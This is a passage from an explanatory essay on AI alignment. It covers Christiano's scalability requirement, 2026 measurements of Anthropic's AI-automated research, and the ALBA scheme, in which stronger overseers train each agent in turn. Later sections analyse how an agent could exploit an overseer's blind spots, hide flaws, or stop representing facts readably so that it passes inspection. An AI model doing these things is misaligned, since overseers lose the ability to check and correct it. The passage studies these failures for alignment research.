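When Christiano defined scalability in 2017, he referred readers to a "more colorful" test, Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, on a page last updated in April 2016. Yudkowsky asked designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. The AI should then remain aligned or fail safely. If its designers predict that it might act destructively, they should treat this as a bug, even if they never expect the AI to have such power. Otherwise the design's safety depends on a guess about what the AI can't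 find out or can't do, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could be very confident of such guesses.

For example, programmers might plan to watch for unexpected gains in an AI's ability and pause it when they see one. This works only if no gain comes faster than they can react. A design that passes the test would have the AI detect the gain itself and pause until somebody approved it. Yudkowsky similarly preferred an AI that follows only the kinds of plan its users have allowed to one that avoids the kinds they have forbidden. New abilities give an AI options that nobody thought to forbid, but the first kind of AI would not use them until its users allowed them. Fallback precautions, such as shielding the AI's hardware from radio signals, could still rely on estimates of what it can actually do.

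The reward button fails both Yudkowsky's test and Christiano's. The copied driver probably passes Yudkowsky's, because a copy trained on recordings would still do exactly what the driver would have done, however much it knew. An AI that suspends itself whenever its abilities grow probably passes too, although it is useless while suspended. Yudkowsky was testing only for safety, whereas Christiano also required that better learning lead to better performance.

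The two men also differed over what happens when one part of a system becomes more powerful than the rest. In the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Christiano asked whether passing the test required a system to be safe even if one subsystem became omniscient while the others did not. He thought this would be a nice but ambitious property. He didn't expect huge differences in power to go unnoticed, since AI systems would be designing the new ones. The reply was that a system which becomes unsafe when part A gets too far ahead of part B should be able to detect this, and should then limit A or shut down.

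Christiano was not persuaded that a design is suspect merely because it fails for a large enough gap. He thought researchers could sometimes say fairly precisely how small the gap has to be. This matters for schemes like ALBA, where the overseer is supposed to become stronger along with the agent. Such a scheme might keep working however much the two improve together, but fail if the agent alone suddenly became much stronger. It could therefore be scalable in Christiano's sense without passing Yudkowsky's test.

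### Why Christiano held to the requirement

As with security and competitiveness, Christiano distrusted people's ability to judge how far a weaker method would take them. Most alignment methods look fine when the AI is weak. Anyone relying on a method they know will eventually break has to estimate when, and it is easy to place the breaking point conveniently beyond the systems anyone is about to build. A researcher who insists on a method with no known breaking point doesn't have to make that estimate.

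The scalability requirement can also reject a method that would be good enough for this century, because it rules out even a method that breaks only at abilities far beyond those of any AI built in that time. Christiano could answer that nobody can identify such a method in advance. That answer is reasonable for research done long before the AI it is meant for exists, but it becomes less convincing as that AI gets closer, because researchers can then test a method on systems only slightly weaker than those it has to handle.

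Christiano's worry about rapid progress also applied to scalability. If machines do much of the research, the abilities of AI systems may change while people are still studying earlier systems. An unscalable method would then need repairs that people might not have time to make, while a scalable one would carry over to the new systems.

Even if there is time for repairs, developers would have to keep investing in alignment research to keep up with the learning algorithms. Whenever that research fell behind, they would have to choose between waiting and deploying a system they could not align. An unscalable method can therefore become uncompetitive. Christiano said this would be acceptable if the continuing investment were modest compared with the investment in capabilities, but he thought it very easy to be too optimistic about this beforehand.

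His remaining argument addressed people who expect alignment to become easier with more computing power. If they are right, he wrote, "we ought to be able to do it now", or at least to explain how the computing power will help. For example, someone who says that future AI systems will be able to check each other's work should be able to explain which system checks which, what it looks for, and why the checker wouldn't make the same mistakes. A precise enough explanation would amount to a scalable proposal, perhaps one that involves some continuing human effort, but without one the expectation is unsupported.

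This is a good reply to anyone counting on more computing power. It is weaker against someone who expects alignment to become easier because researchers will have powerful systems to experiment on. A doctor who can't yet say which treatment will work can still reasonably expect a new disease to be easier to treat after a year of studying patients. Christiano's answer was his 2016 argument that waiting for prosaic AGI would teach researchers very little. If experiments on advanced models are more informative than he expected, this part of his case for scalability is much weaker.

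### A method for finding problems to work on

Christiano's own guess was that doing nothing would turn out fine, and he did not present scalability as a condition of survival. His limiting test assumed that there would be no progress in designing rewards. It also assumed that reinforcement learning, broadly construed, would remain a dominant method in AI, which he considered "plausible though unlikely". He described thinking about such unfavourable futures as "a methodological strategy" for finding research problems.

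Comparing this strategy with the alternatives he considered clarifies his reasons for choosing it. One alternative was to start from a detailed vision of how advanced AI could be aligned, as MIRI did, and work on whatever problems stood in the way. Most of the researchers he knew who objected to MIRI's agenda did so because they found the vision implausible. People who disagree about the vision have no agreed rules for settling the matter, and even spectacular success on the agenda wouldn't reassure those who doubt it.

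As another alternative, Christiano had earlier asked whether we could write a program as useful as a well-motivated person if we had black-box access to the same human-level cognitive abilities. He still recommended thinking about this question, but it was imprecise, and the abilities people eventually build may not come in the form it assumes. Researchers who study scalability can work with actual learning algorithms, whose details they know. Christiano admitted that some of the vagueness returns when they have to decide which kinds of progress a method should survive.

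Researchers could also practise on tasks where control is already difficult, such as those that machines do better than people and that people can't easily evaluate. He thought this was reasonable and probably not very different from work on scalability. It also doesn't need a complicated argument about the future to show that the problems are real. However, he noted that the stakes in existing cases are small and that developers can mostly get by with ad hoc fixes.

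He was less sure about artificial analogies. In one, a learning agent has a goal that it finds hard to communicate, and it has an AI assistant with much more computing power. Researchers would have to design the assistant and tell the agent how to use it. But the agent could pass its reward signal to the assistant, which would solve the game without teaching researchers how to help humans, who have no such signal to pass on.

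Christiano wanted researchers to aim for full scalability and to relax the requirement only after finding a fundamental obstruction, and then perhaps only slightly. He didn't claim that missing the target would be fatal, and his allowance for modest continuing work was already a considerable concession. Someone could accept everything he wrote about scalability and still prefer to spend the next two years on a method that will last for five. His guess that an hour of alignment work matters about ten times as much if AI comes soon gives some support to that choice, since the scalable method might not be ready in time.

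### How fast AI research was moving in 2026

In 2017 the argument from speed depended on the possibility that AI research might one day be substantially automated. Anthropic has since published measurements of how far this has gone inside the company. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes an index that rates tasks from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborated", which means it did large parts of the task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

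According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Even if the levels are accurate, they only measure who does the work, and models could improve at the same rate as before while AI did more of it.

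Anthropic's safety policy sets a separate threshold for the rate of improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the central definition as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years at ...". Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet the threshold. Automation, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the faster progress.

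In August Anthropic judged that it had not reached this point. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had now met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.

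Between those two judgments, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main measurement, which was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI develops its own successor) reports METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true speed-up, and its best guess that AI caused about 80% of it. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. That is less than a doubling, though the threshold requires only that AI account for a substantial part.

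METR also thought that Anthropic might have been late to notice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's November findings as showing that it had been crossed since. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report.

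Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The evidence also comes from one company and from abilities that benchmarks can measure. It is good evidence that progress there became faster, but weaker evidence of how much of the change AI caused.

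Staff reports would have given a very different impression. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Even if we believe them, a twelvefold gain in part of a process can do much less for the whole. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

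1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic had already encountered an example of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code.

The same arithmetic can work against an alignment method that people have to keep repairing. Suppose a method breaks after every year's worth of progress at the old pace, and a team needs eight months to fix it. At the old pace, the team finishes with four months to spare. At twice the pace, the method breaks every six months, so the team falls two months further behind each time unless it works a third faster. AI may help, but any step that needs human judgment will be hard to speed up. A scalable method wouldn't need these repairs. But a team that needed only three months for each fix would still keep up at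 double the pace, so the 2026 figures make scalability more valuable without showing that it's necessary.

The figures also support Christiano's distrust of forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi pointed out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened. Developers who wait to see progress speed up before starting the next repair would therefore probably start late.

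Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, which is far from certain, what she called a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Increasingly automated research might also change which kinds of progress occur. Christiano asked only that methods keep working through simple, foreseeable kinds of progress, such as faster computers and better optimizers. Automated researchers could just as well invent an unforeseen way of learning, and a method that was scalable in his modest sense might then need repairs like any other.

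## How ALBA trains each agent with a stronger overseer

An optimizer that keeps improving will eventually exploit flaws in a fixed objective, so ALBA, Christiano's 2016 bootstrapping proposal, improves the objective too. Before developers train a more capable agent, they build a more capable overseer to score it.

A human overseer can judge a weak agent but will miss flaws in the plans of a much more capable one. A powerful AI might catch those flaws, but developers could rely on its judgment only if it was already aligned, which is what they were trying to achieve. Christiano proposed giving the overseer more time, since an agent can often do better when it has longer to think. A club chess player who studies a position for an hour can find mistakes in a move that a stronger player made in one second. In ALBA, a trusted agent spends a long time judging individual decisions of a slightly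 stronger agent, which then becomes the next trusted overseer.

### The algorithm

The scheme alternates between fast agents, called A, and slow overseers, called B:

1. A human, B0, rewards a weak learner, A1, for good decisions.
2. Developers run the trained A1 many times, with an external memory that holds intermediate results. This whole process is B1. It is much slower than A1 but makes better decisions.
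3. B1 takes over as overseer and rewards a more capable learner, A2.
4. Many runs of A2 make up B2, which trains A3, and so on up to A_N, the agent that acts in the world.

In pseudocode:

```
ALBA(H, N):
    B = H
    for n = 1 to N:
        A = Train(overseer = B, capacity = c_n)
        if n < N:
            B = Amplify(A)     # many runs of A, plus memory
    return A

Train(overseer, capacity):
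    A = new learner limited to this capacity
    for each training step:
        x = next input
        a = A's choice of action for x
        with small probability ε:
            A learns from overseer's reward for (x, a)
        otherwise:
            A learns what it can from x without a reward
    return A
```

Iterated amplification, the better-known scheme that Christiano developed afterwards, descends from ALBA and keeps this alternation.

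ALBA left open how the expert trains the first agent. Christiano's January 2017 slides list different options: the agent might copy the expert's decisions, learn from the expert's feedback, or infer what the expert wants from the expert's behavior. In the slides, the expert and the agent work together in the second step, although B1 could in principle consist of A1 alone.

In *alba*, Christiano wrote the scheme as a program to describe precisely how it would work. Its main function takes a human, H, and a number of rounds, and is supposed to return an agent "aligned with H but much smarter". Nobody had a good enough learning algorithm for the central step, so the program uses a stand-in. He warned that the code had "deal-breaking problems" and would definitely not produce an aligned agent if someone connected it to powerful AI.

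### What each agent learns to do

ALBA sets each learner a one-step problem. The learner receives an input *x*, chooses an action *a* and may receive a reward *r* for that action. It should choose whichever action has the highest expected reward, E[*r* | *x*, *a*]. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead maximizes a sum of rewards over time, such as

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

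An agent that maximizes the sum of its scores can gain from a poor decision today if it leads the overseer to score more generously next month, for instance by putting the overseer in a good mood. A one-step learner gets no credit for next month's scores, so it can make sound long-term decisions only if the overseer considers the future when scoring the present action. If closing a road would cause a month of complaints and then years of quieter streets, the overseer has to forecast the quieter streets and include them in the score for closing the road.

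This makes the quality of the overseer very important. In the discussion of *ALBA: can you be “aligned” at increased “capacity”?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one commenter observed that all of an agent's planning power comes from the feedback it receives, so we should expect the agent to be basically incompetent wherever the feedback is. The one-step design prevents the agent from gaining competence by learning from delayed results, and the amplified overseer has to make up for that loss.

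The overseer judges only a small fraction of the learner's actions. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes the same arrangement with a person as overseer. The system consults a human with a very small probability and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have told it to do. In more familiar arrangements, a human either tells the system what to do or watches it and can step in. ALBA replaces the human's instruction with a score, and from the second round onwards it also replaces the human as overseer. The learner must not be able to tell which actions the overseer will score, or it could learn to behave well only on those.

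Each learner also has a capability limit, c_n, which rises each round. Developers could set it by choosing a smaller model or stopping training early. The limit keeps each agent weaker than its overseer. If A1 were much more capable than the human, it might learn to produce plans whose faults the human couldn't see, and every later agent would inherit the problem. Treating capability as one number is a simplification, since A2 might be better than B1 at forecasting queues but worse at noticing dangers to children.

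### How many small decisions make one careful judgment

ALBA turns a fast agent into a slow but stronger one by putting it in an artificial environment where each action is a step of thinking. In each run, the agent sees a small part of the problem and chooses one operation, and other runs continue from there.

The program implements this environment. An agent can view a message, ask a new agent a question and wait for the answer, or reply to whoever asked it a question, which ends its own task. Messages can contain numbered pointers to other messages, so an agent can pass a long report to another agent without reading it. Nothing in this environment changes once written. An agent that answers one question and then gets another will remember the first exchange only if the asker addresses the version of the agent that gave the answer. Christiano combined this system with another layer related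 to meta-execution, his later method for dividing a question among agents that each see only part of it.

For this to work, each learner has to become good at choosing useful operations as well as giving finished answers. The first-round overseer might therefore score A1 for asking a sensible question.

People must also decide what goes into the external memory. *ALBA requires incremental design of good long-term memory systems* points out that they can decide this gradually. At first, they only need to know what a fairly weak agent should store. Once trained, that agent helps them choose what a stronger one should store, so nobody has to know in advance what the most powerful agent will need. The post calls this a good reason for optimism and also one of the "most magic" parts of the scheme. However, the optimism depends on the early choices. For example, if the first agents don't record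 near-accidents, a later agent won't have those records to consult, even if it understands their value.

### A traffic plan in two rounds

Suppose a city wants an AI to plan its traffic, and a traffic engineer serves as B0.

In the first round, A1 learns to answer small questions that the engineer can easily judge. For instance, the engineer tells it that Mill Street carries 400 cars an hour and asks where they will go if the street closes. At other times, A1 gets a half-finished assessment of a plan and has to suggest what to check next. The engineer scores a few of its answers. After training, A1's answers are no better than hers, but it gives them immediately.

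Developers now build B1 by running A1 thousands of times, and ask B1 to score a plan to close Mill Street from 0 to 1. One run of A1 asks which roads will take the diverted cars. A second answers that most will use School Lane and the rest the ring road. A third asks what is on School Lane, and a fourth finds a primary school in the city's records. Other runs look at ambulances, bus timetables and deliveries to shops. The last run reads the summaries and gives the plan 0.3, because the plan shortens journeys through the centre but sends about 250 extra cars an hour past the school. The engineer could have done the work of any one of these runs in a minute, but few engineers would have time to do all of it for every plan.

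In the second round, A2 proposes closures for a whole district, and B1 scores only a tiny fraction of the proposals. Sometimes two plans look equally good at a glance, but B1 gives 0.3 to the one that uses School Lane and 0.8 to the one that uses the ring road. With enough training, A2 learns to quickly recognize and avoid plans like the first, without going through B1's thousands of steps.

If two rounds are enough, A2 plans the city's traffic. If not, developers run A2 many times to build B2. A single run of A2 can now assess a district closure immediately, so B2 can use its time to compare plans for the entire city. B2 then trains A3 to propose such plans.

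### What "aligned at capacity c" means

Christiano's argument that the last agent will be aligned depends on the phrase "aligned at capacity c", by which he meant that the agent "for every input, tries to do what we want, and has competence c". An agent with a low *c* can make many mistakes and still be aligned. For example, a weak A1 that overlooks the school is aligned as long as it isn't trying to hide the school from the engineer.

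According to the forum post, the phrase makes no sense because alignment can't be separated from capacity. A reward might match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people have thought of. The human could pass this reward to A1, B1 could pass it to A2, and so on, without anyone's goal drifting. Eventually some agent would be powerful enough to push the world into extraordinary circumstances, where the same reward would have disastrous results. One could say that the agents became misaligned only at the end, or equally that A1, or even the human, was never aligned.

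Christiano replied that the objection fails if "aligned" describes what the agent is trying to do. If an agent picks a reward for its successor, and people can clearly see that maximizing it would take away their control, then the agent has already failed to try its best for them. Another commenter thought this missed the usual case, in which people notice only later that the reward conflicts with their interests. A further comment said the core problem was establishing what people really want in all circumstances, including exotic ones. Christiano answered that he didn't know what the other person really wanted, even in everyday matters, but could still try his best to help them get it, and that this would be enough to avert a catastrophe. He would say the same if the other person were an alien.

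The reply works as a defence of the concept, because we can tell a clumsy friend from an enemy without a complete account of the friend's values. But ALBA passes on an overseer's friendly motive only indirectly, through scores, and a well-meaning overseer can give scores that teach its student something harmful. Christiano granted that an agent might not know how to tell its successor to leave people in control, or might generalize in an unintended way. He described these as problems to consider one by one.

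Christiano also separated the choice of reward from the robustness of the learner. In his example, a supervised learner is basically trying to do what he wants on the inputs it has trained on, and won't kill him there except by incompetence, but it may fail catastrophically on inputs it hasn't seen. Because "aligned at capacity c" covers every input, ALBA needs a learning method without that weakness. ALBA supplies good rewards, and Christiano assumed that somebody else would supply the robust learner. He said he was open to the possibility that building that learner was the real substance of the problem. He also suggested that "benign", a term he was using by then but hadn't yet formalized, might prove more useful than "aligned at capacity c".

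### The induction from the human to the last agent

The argument rests on two claims, which Christiano called lemmas. Let c_n be the capacity of the fast agent A_n, and b_n the capacity of the slow overseer B_n.

According to the Oversight Lemma, an aligned overseer that is more capable than the agent it trains will produce an aligned agent. If the overseer B_(n−1) is aligned at capacity b_(n−1), and b_(n−1) > c_n, then the agent A_n will be aligned at capacity c_n.

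According to the Bootstrapping Lemma, if an agent A_n is aligned at capacity c_n, then running it many times gives a more capable agent, B_n, that is still aligned, at some capacity b_n > c_n.

The Oversight Lemma and the Bootstrapping Lemma together give a proof by induction. The human B0 is aligned, since a person tries to do what that person wants. A1 is less capable than the human, so it is aligned by the Oversight Lemma. By the Bootstrapping Lemma, B1 is aligned and more capable than A1. Developers can now set c2 higher than c1 but lower than b1, so A2 is aligned by the Oversight Lemma. They repeat these steps until they reach A_N.

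Without the first lemma, a wise and well-meaning B1 might still train an A2 that works against people. Without the second, A1 could never become better than a fast version of the engineer. Christiano proved neither lemma, and both have flaws.

Even if both are true, the induction shows only that every agent in the chain is aligned. Whether the agents become powerful depends on how much each round adds. If capacity rose by 1 in the first round, ½ in the second, ¼ in the third, and so on, it would never rise by more than 2 in total, however many rounds developers ran. For ALBA to keep up with ever better unaligned systems, the gains from amplification must not shrink like this.

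### What the judgments cost

Because A_N acts without its overseer, nearly all the additional cost of ALBA is in training.

Suppose that one training step costs 1 unit and one judgment by the overseer costs 10,000, which is about right if the overseer makes 10,000 calls to the previous agent at roughly 1 unit each. If the overseer judges a fraction ε of the steps, the average cost per step is

1 + 10,000ε.

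Judging every step would make training about 10,000 times as expensive. Judging one step in 10,000 would double the cost, which might lead a company to refuse the method. Judging one in 100,000 would add 10%, which a company would hardly notice.

Each judgment by an overseer stays at 10,000 calls only because ALBA trains a new fast agent in every round. If developers skipped the training and built B2 out of 10,000 copies of B1, each making 10,000 calls to A1, one judgment by B2 would take 100 million calls, and one by B3 would take a trillion. ALBA builds B2 from runs of A2 instead, so a judgment takes 10,000 calls, the same as for B1. Each call takes more compute as the agents grow, but so does each training step for the next agent, and the ratio between them stays about the same.

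Training the earlier agents also adds to the total cost. The earlier runs together add about 11% to the cost of the last run if each run costs ten times as much as the one before, and roughly double it if each costs twice as much. A constant overhead of either size would fail Christiano's strict criterion for competitiveness. Developers might avoid most of this overhead by starting each agent from the previous agent's weights, which would preserve most of the earlier training.

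ALBA also needs human labour. If A1 needs 10,000 judgments and the engineer spends six minutes on each, the first round takes 1,000 hours of her time. If later overseers consist entirely of AI, further rounds add nothing to that total. If she remains part of every overseer, as the expert does in the slides, each round adds more hours, and the scheme becomes harder to reconcile with Christiano's view that efficient systems would eventually run with almost no human labour.

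### Learning from few judgments

Because of these figures, ALBA depended on a learner that needs very few scores. If the overseer judges one step in 100,000, it scores only 10,000 actions in a run of a billion steps, and A2 has to learn what makes a good traffic plan from those scores alone.

ALBA saves time only if its learner generalizes, and Christiano's program includes a worst-case version whose learner doesn't. It memorizes what the overseer does and asks again whenever it meets a new situation. Christiano said that this version would work, but wished anyone good luck "getting it to do anything". It needs a new judgment for every new traffic plan, so the final agent can never be faster than its overseer on anything it hasn't already seen.

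An overseer's old judgments are of limited help in training a new agent, so every round needs new scores. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* contrasts this kind of training with image classification, where researchers can label a set of pictures once and use it for many models. When a system has a large range of possible outputs and an overseer evaluates whatever it produces, the feedback is effectively specific to that system. Different systems may also change their surroundings in different ways and so need different training data. For example, the engineer's scores for A1's answers about single streets are little help in evaluating A2's plans for a district.

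To get by with fewer scored steps, Christiano hoped to use the unscored ones as well. In his essay on cheap control, preserved on Arbital, he pointed out that the data developers would have used to train an unaligned system can still be very informative as unlabelled data. A2 could learn how cars move through the city from ordinary traffic records, and would then need the overseer's scores only to learn which outcomes are good. He also suggested choosing the most informative examples for the overseer to score, or inventing new ones. If the overseer has already scored fifty plans for quiet suburbs, scoring another would teach A2 little and reveal little about it.

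He had an estimate of how rare judgments could become if a second model predicts the overseer's scores and the real judgments serve only to correct it. Let δ be the predictor's typical (root-mean-square) error. The corrections then add noise to each reward with a standard deviation of about

δ / √ε.

If scores run from 0 to 1, the predictor is typically wrong by 0.01, and the overseer judges one step in 100,000, the noise has a standard deviation of about 3. That is about three times the whole range of real scores, so the learner has to average it out over a great many steps. Christiano's rule of thumb was to make the fraction of steps the overseer judges, ε, about as large as the predictor's typical error, δ, which reduces the noise to √δ. By that rule, an overseer that judges one step in 100,000 would need a predictor with a typical error of only 0.00001. So a developer who wants to keep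 the surcharge to 10% must predict the overseer extremely well or accept noisy rewards.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations at all, so they were not interested in the deeper difficulties that amplification was supposed to address. He worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) partly to motivate research on those difficulties.

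The doubt was too pessimistic about human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents could learn to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the reward function. People compared pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour, and the agents needed this feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. That was a large step towards rare supervision, but ALBA needs feedback to be much rarer still. If each judgment uses 10,000 units, scoring 1% of the steps would use 100 times as many units as the rest of the training. The people in the experiment were also making quick comparisons of behaviour they could easily follow, so the result doesn't show how many judgments an agent needs when each one condenses hours of work.

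Learning from scarce rewards is still an active research topic. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for tasks in which almost every step earns a reward of zero. It uses semi-supervised learning to learn from those steps as well as the rare ones with a nonzero reward. This problem resembles ALBA's but is a little easier, because a zero from the task is a real score. In ALBA, the learner gets no information about whether an unscored plan is good or bad.

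### Which choices made ALBA cheap and which let it scale

Infrequent judgments and a fast final agent help make ALBA competitive. ALBA also doesn't specify a learning algorithm, so developers can use whatever algorithm an unaligned competitor would use. But the algorithm must be robust on unfamiliar inputs and learn from few scores, and a competitor's algorithm needn't meet either requirement.

The rising sequence of overseers helps ALBA scale. Nobody writes the objective by hand, and each overseer consists of the most capable agent trained so far. When someone invents a better optimizer, developers replace the old one with it, raise the capability limits and run more rounds. They can't use the better optimizer at full strength under the old overseer, because the Oversight Lemma requires the overseer to be more capable than the agent it trains. ALBA therefore scales only if developers extend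 the chain whenever learning improves, but they can do so by repeating the same procedure, without a new alignment idea each time.

Christiano needed the capability limits and the one-step rewards for the safety argument, though both make the agents less capable and neither directly serves either requirement. He could hope that the capability limits would matter little in the end, because they are strictest for early agents that nobody intends to deploy.

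ALBA scales only with progress in learning. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, an outside assessment, argued that ALBA can copy the part of a system's ability that we can explain as learning from feedback. That includes recognizing objects, where there is feedback on whether the system was right, but not philosophy, because people who give feedback on a philosophical argument need some way of thinking about it that didn't itself come from feedback. An AI might also be powerful because its designers understood reasoning well enough to program it, or because it resembled a human brain, and ALBA would offer no equivalent to either. Christiano agreed that AI has many drivers other than learning, but he thought learning was the dominant one in powerful systems, which made it more urgent and easier to study. He also thought it posed much harder safety problems than the alternatives,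 and he got stuck on learning even when he tried to analyse evolution, brain-inspired designs or explicit reasoning.

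## Where ALBA's argument for alignment fails

Christiano thought the weakest step in the argument for ALBA was the Oversight Lemma, the claim that an aligned overseer produces an aligned agent if the overseer is more capable. An overseer can judge almost every action better than the agent does and still be wrong about the one the agent chooses.

### When the agent knows something its overseer doesn't

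In the traffic example, B1 scores the plans that A2 proposes. Suppose A2 is choosing between 1,000 plans. For 999 of them, it has no information that would improve on B1's judgment, so it should defer to B1. The remaining plan looks excellent only because it relies on a count of cars on School Lane taken during the school holidays. A2 can detect this because it has processed the raw sensor records. B1 sees the finished plan and gives it 0.95, the highest score. An agent trying to improve traffic would drop this plan, but training rewards A2 for the score, so A2 learns to submit it.

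The lemma requires that the agent be unable to predict which way the overseer's score is wrong. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states this condition, which Christiano had earlier set for approval-directed agents. In the example, the condition holds for 999 plans and fails for the one A2 picks. A search for the highest score tends to end at such exceptions.

Extra capability doesn't guarantee the condition, because hiding a flaw can be much easier than finding it. A laptop can instantly multiply two 300-digit primes, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product with any existing computer. Yudkowsky gave another example in a 2018 critique that MIRI published with Christiano's replies. An AI writes a program that solves Rubik's Cubes but also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. It is easy to test whether the program solves cubes, but far harder to test whether the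 AI optimized it only for that. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem.

One of Christiano's two hopes for closing the gap was that the overseer could be so much stronger than the agent that the agent would rarely know anything the overseer couldn't work out. Developers would then have to keep each agent much weaker than its overseer, so each round would gain less and they would need more rounds. Even a large advantage might not be enough where hiding something is as easy as multiplying primes and finding it is as hard as factoring the product.

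He also hoped to give the overseer access to the agent's internal state, for instance by training a second model that shares the agent's weights to explain the agent's decisions. B1 would lower the score if it could see that A2 had recognized the holiday count.

This could backfire if the score depends on what B1 reads, because training would then favour internal states that look good to B1. A2 might stop relying on bad counts, or it might keep relying on them and stop representing the fact in a form B1 can read. Both changes would get the same score. One commenter described a subtler failure, in which the agent thinks about an unrelated topic in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation, only because training rewarded that way of thinking. B1 could read every thought and find no bad intention, because the agent never thinks about deceiving anyone.

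Developers could keep these readings out of the reward and use them only for inspection, much as OpenAI avoided training against its model's written reasoning. B1's score would be as poorly informed as before, but people would have a chance of noticing. If developers retrained the agent each time it failed an inspection, until it passed, they would be optimizing it to pass inspections.

### How errors grow through the levels

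A small gap matters because ALBA builds judgments out of earlier judgments. Suppose A1 fails on one query in a million, B1 makes 1,000 calls to A1 for each judgment, one failed call spoils the judgment, and failures are independent. The probability that B1 fails is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%.

If training passes this rate on unchanged, A2 fails on one query in a thousand. B2 makes 1,000 calls to A2, so the probability that it fails is

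1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%.

B3 would fail practically every time. Each round multiplies the failure rates by about 1,000, as long as they are small. For B3 to fail at most 1% of the time, A1 could fail on at most about one query in 100 billion.

Testing could hardly confirm a rate like that. The engineer would have to judge about a million of A1's answers to see even one failure in a million. At six minutes each, that is roughly 50 years of full-time work. Yudkowsky made a similar estimate for a scheme that compares predictors of human behaviour with real people. If a dishonest predictor shifts one part in a million of its probability to messages it has chosen, a million samples change the odds against it only by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million samples, each of which requires a person to think for a day. Christiano guessed that a cleverer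 method could work with a fixed number of samples per bad predictor, but by then he had become pessimistic about the scheme for other reasons.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that one failure ruins a judgment. If one run of A1 miscounts the diverted cars, another may detect that the figure exceeds the road's capacity. The assumption that training preserves every error may also be pessimistic. If B1 gives a random wrong score to one plan in a thousand, A2 can learn the pattern in the other 999 and become more reliable than its overseer.

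However, the calculation optimistically treats failures as accidents that happen at a fixed rate. Training rewards A2 for plans that B1 overrates, so A2's plans will trigger B1's mistakes more often than randomly chosen plans would. The calculation also assumes that training adds no errors, though a learner that gets few scores and encounters unfamiliar plans will almost certainly add some.

Assuming independence can make the estimate too high or too low. B1's calls all go to copies of one agent, which share blind spots. If their failures cluster in the same judgments, fewer judgments contain a failure, and B1 does better than 0.1%. But a question that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, so taking a vote among several copies protects less than it seems to.

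The kind of failure also matters. Christiano told Yudkowsky that imperfect agents would "mess up all over the place", and that he wanted a design in which "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". If all its failures are honest mistakes, a B2 that fails 63% of the time is useless but not hostile. It is still dangerous as an overseer because its scores decide what A3 learns. The induction therefore needs overseers that are competent as well as benign.

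In a later exchange about iterated amplification, which has the same structure, a participant asked how an overseer that is reliable only on average could certify its successor, since it might be good at finding the flaws of every possible agent except the one it was training. Christiano answered that about half of the overseer's work would consist of repeatedly checking the current agent, so an overseer that failed at this would not be performing well on average. The participant then asked what "most" would mean in the conclusion that the agent is safe at most steps, since with more than 100 steps and a 99% success rate, some of the agents could still be hostile. Christiano's answer removes the original counterexample, but the argument is an induction, so every step has to hold.

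### Whether "aligned" means the same thing at each level

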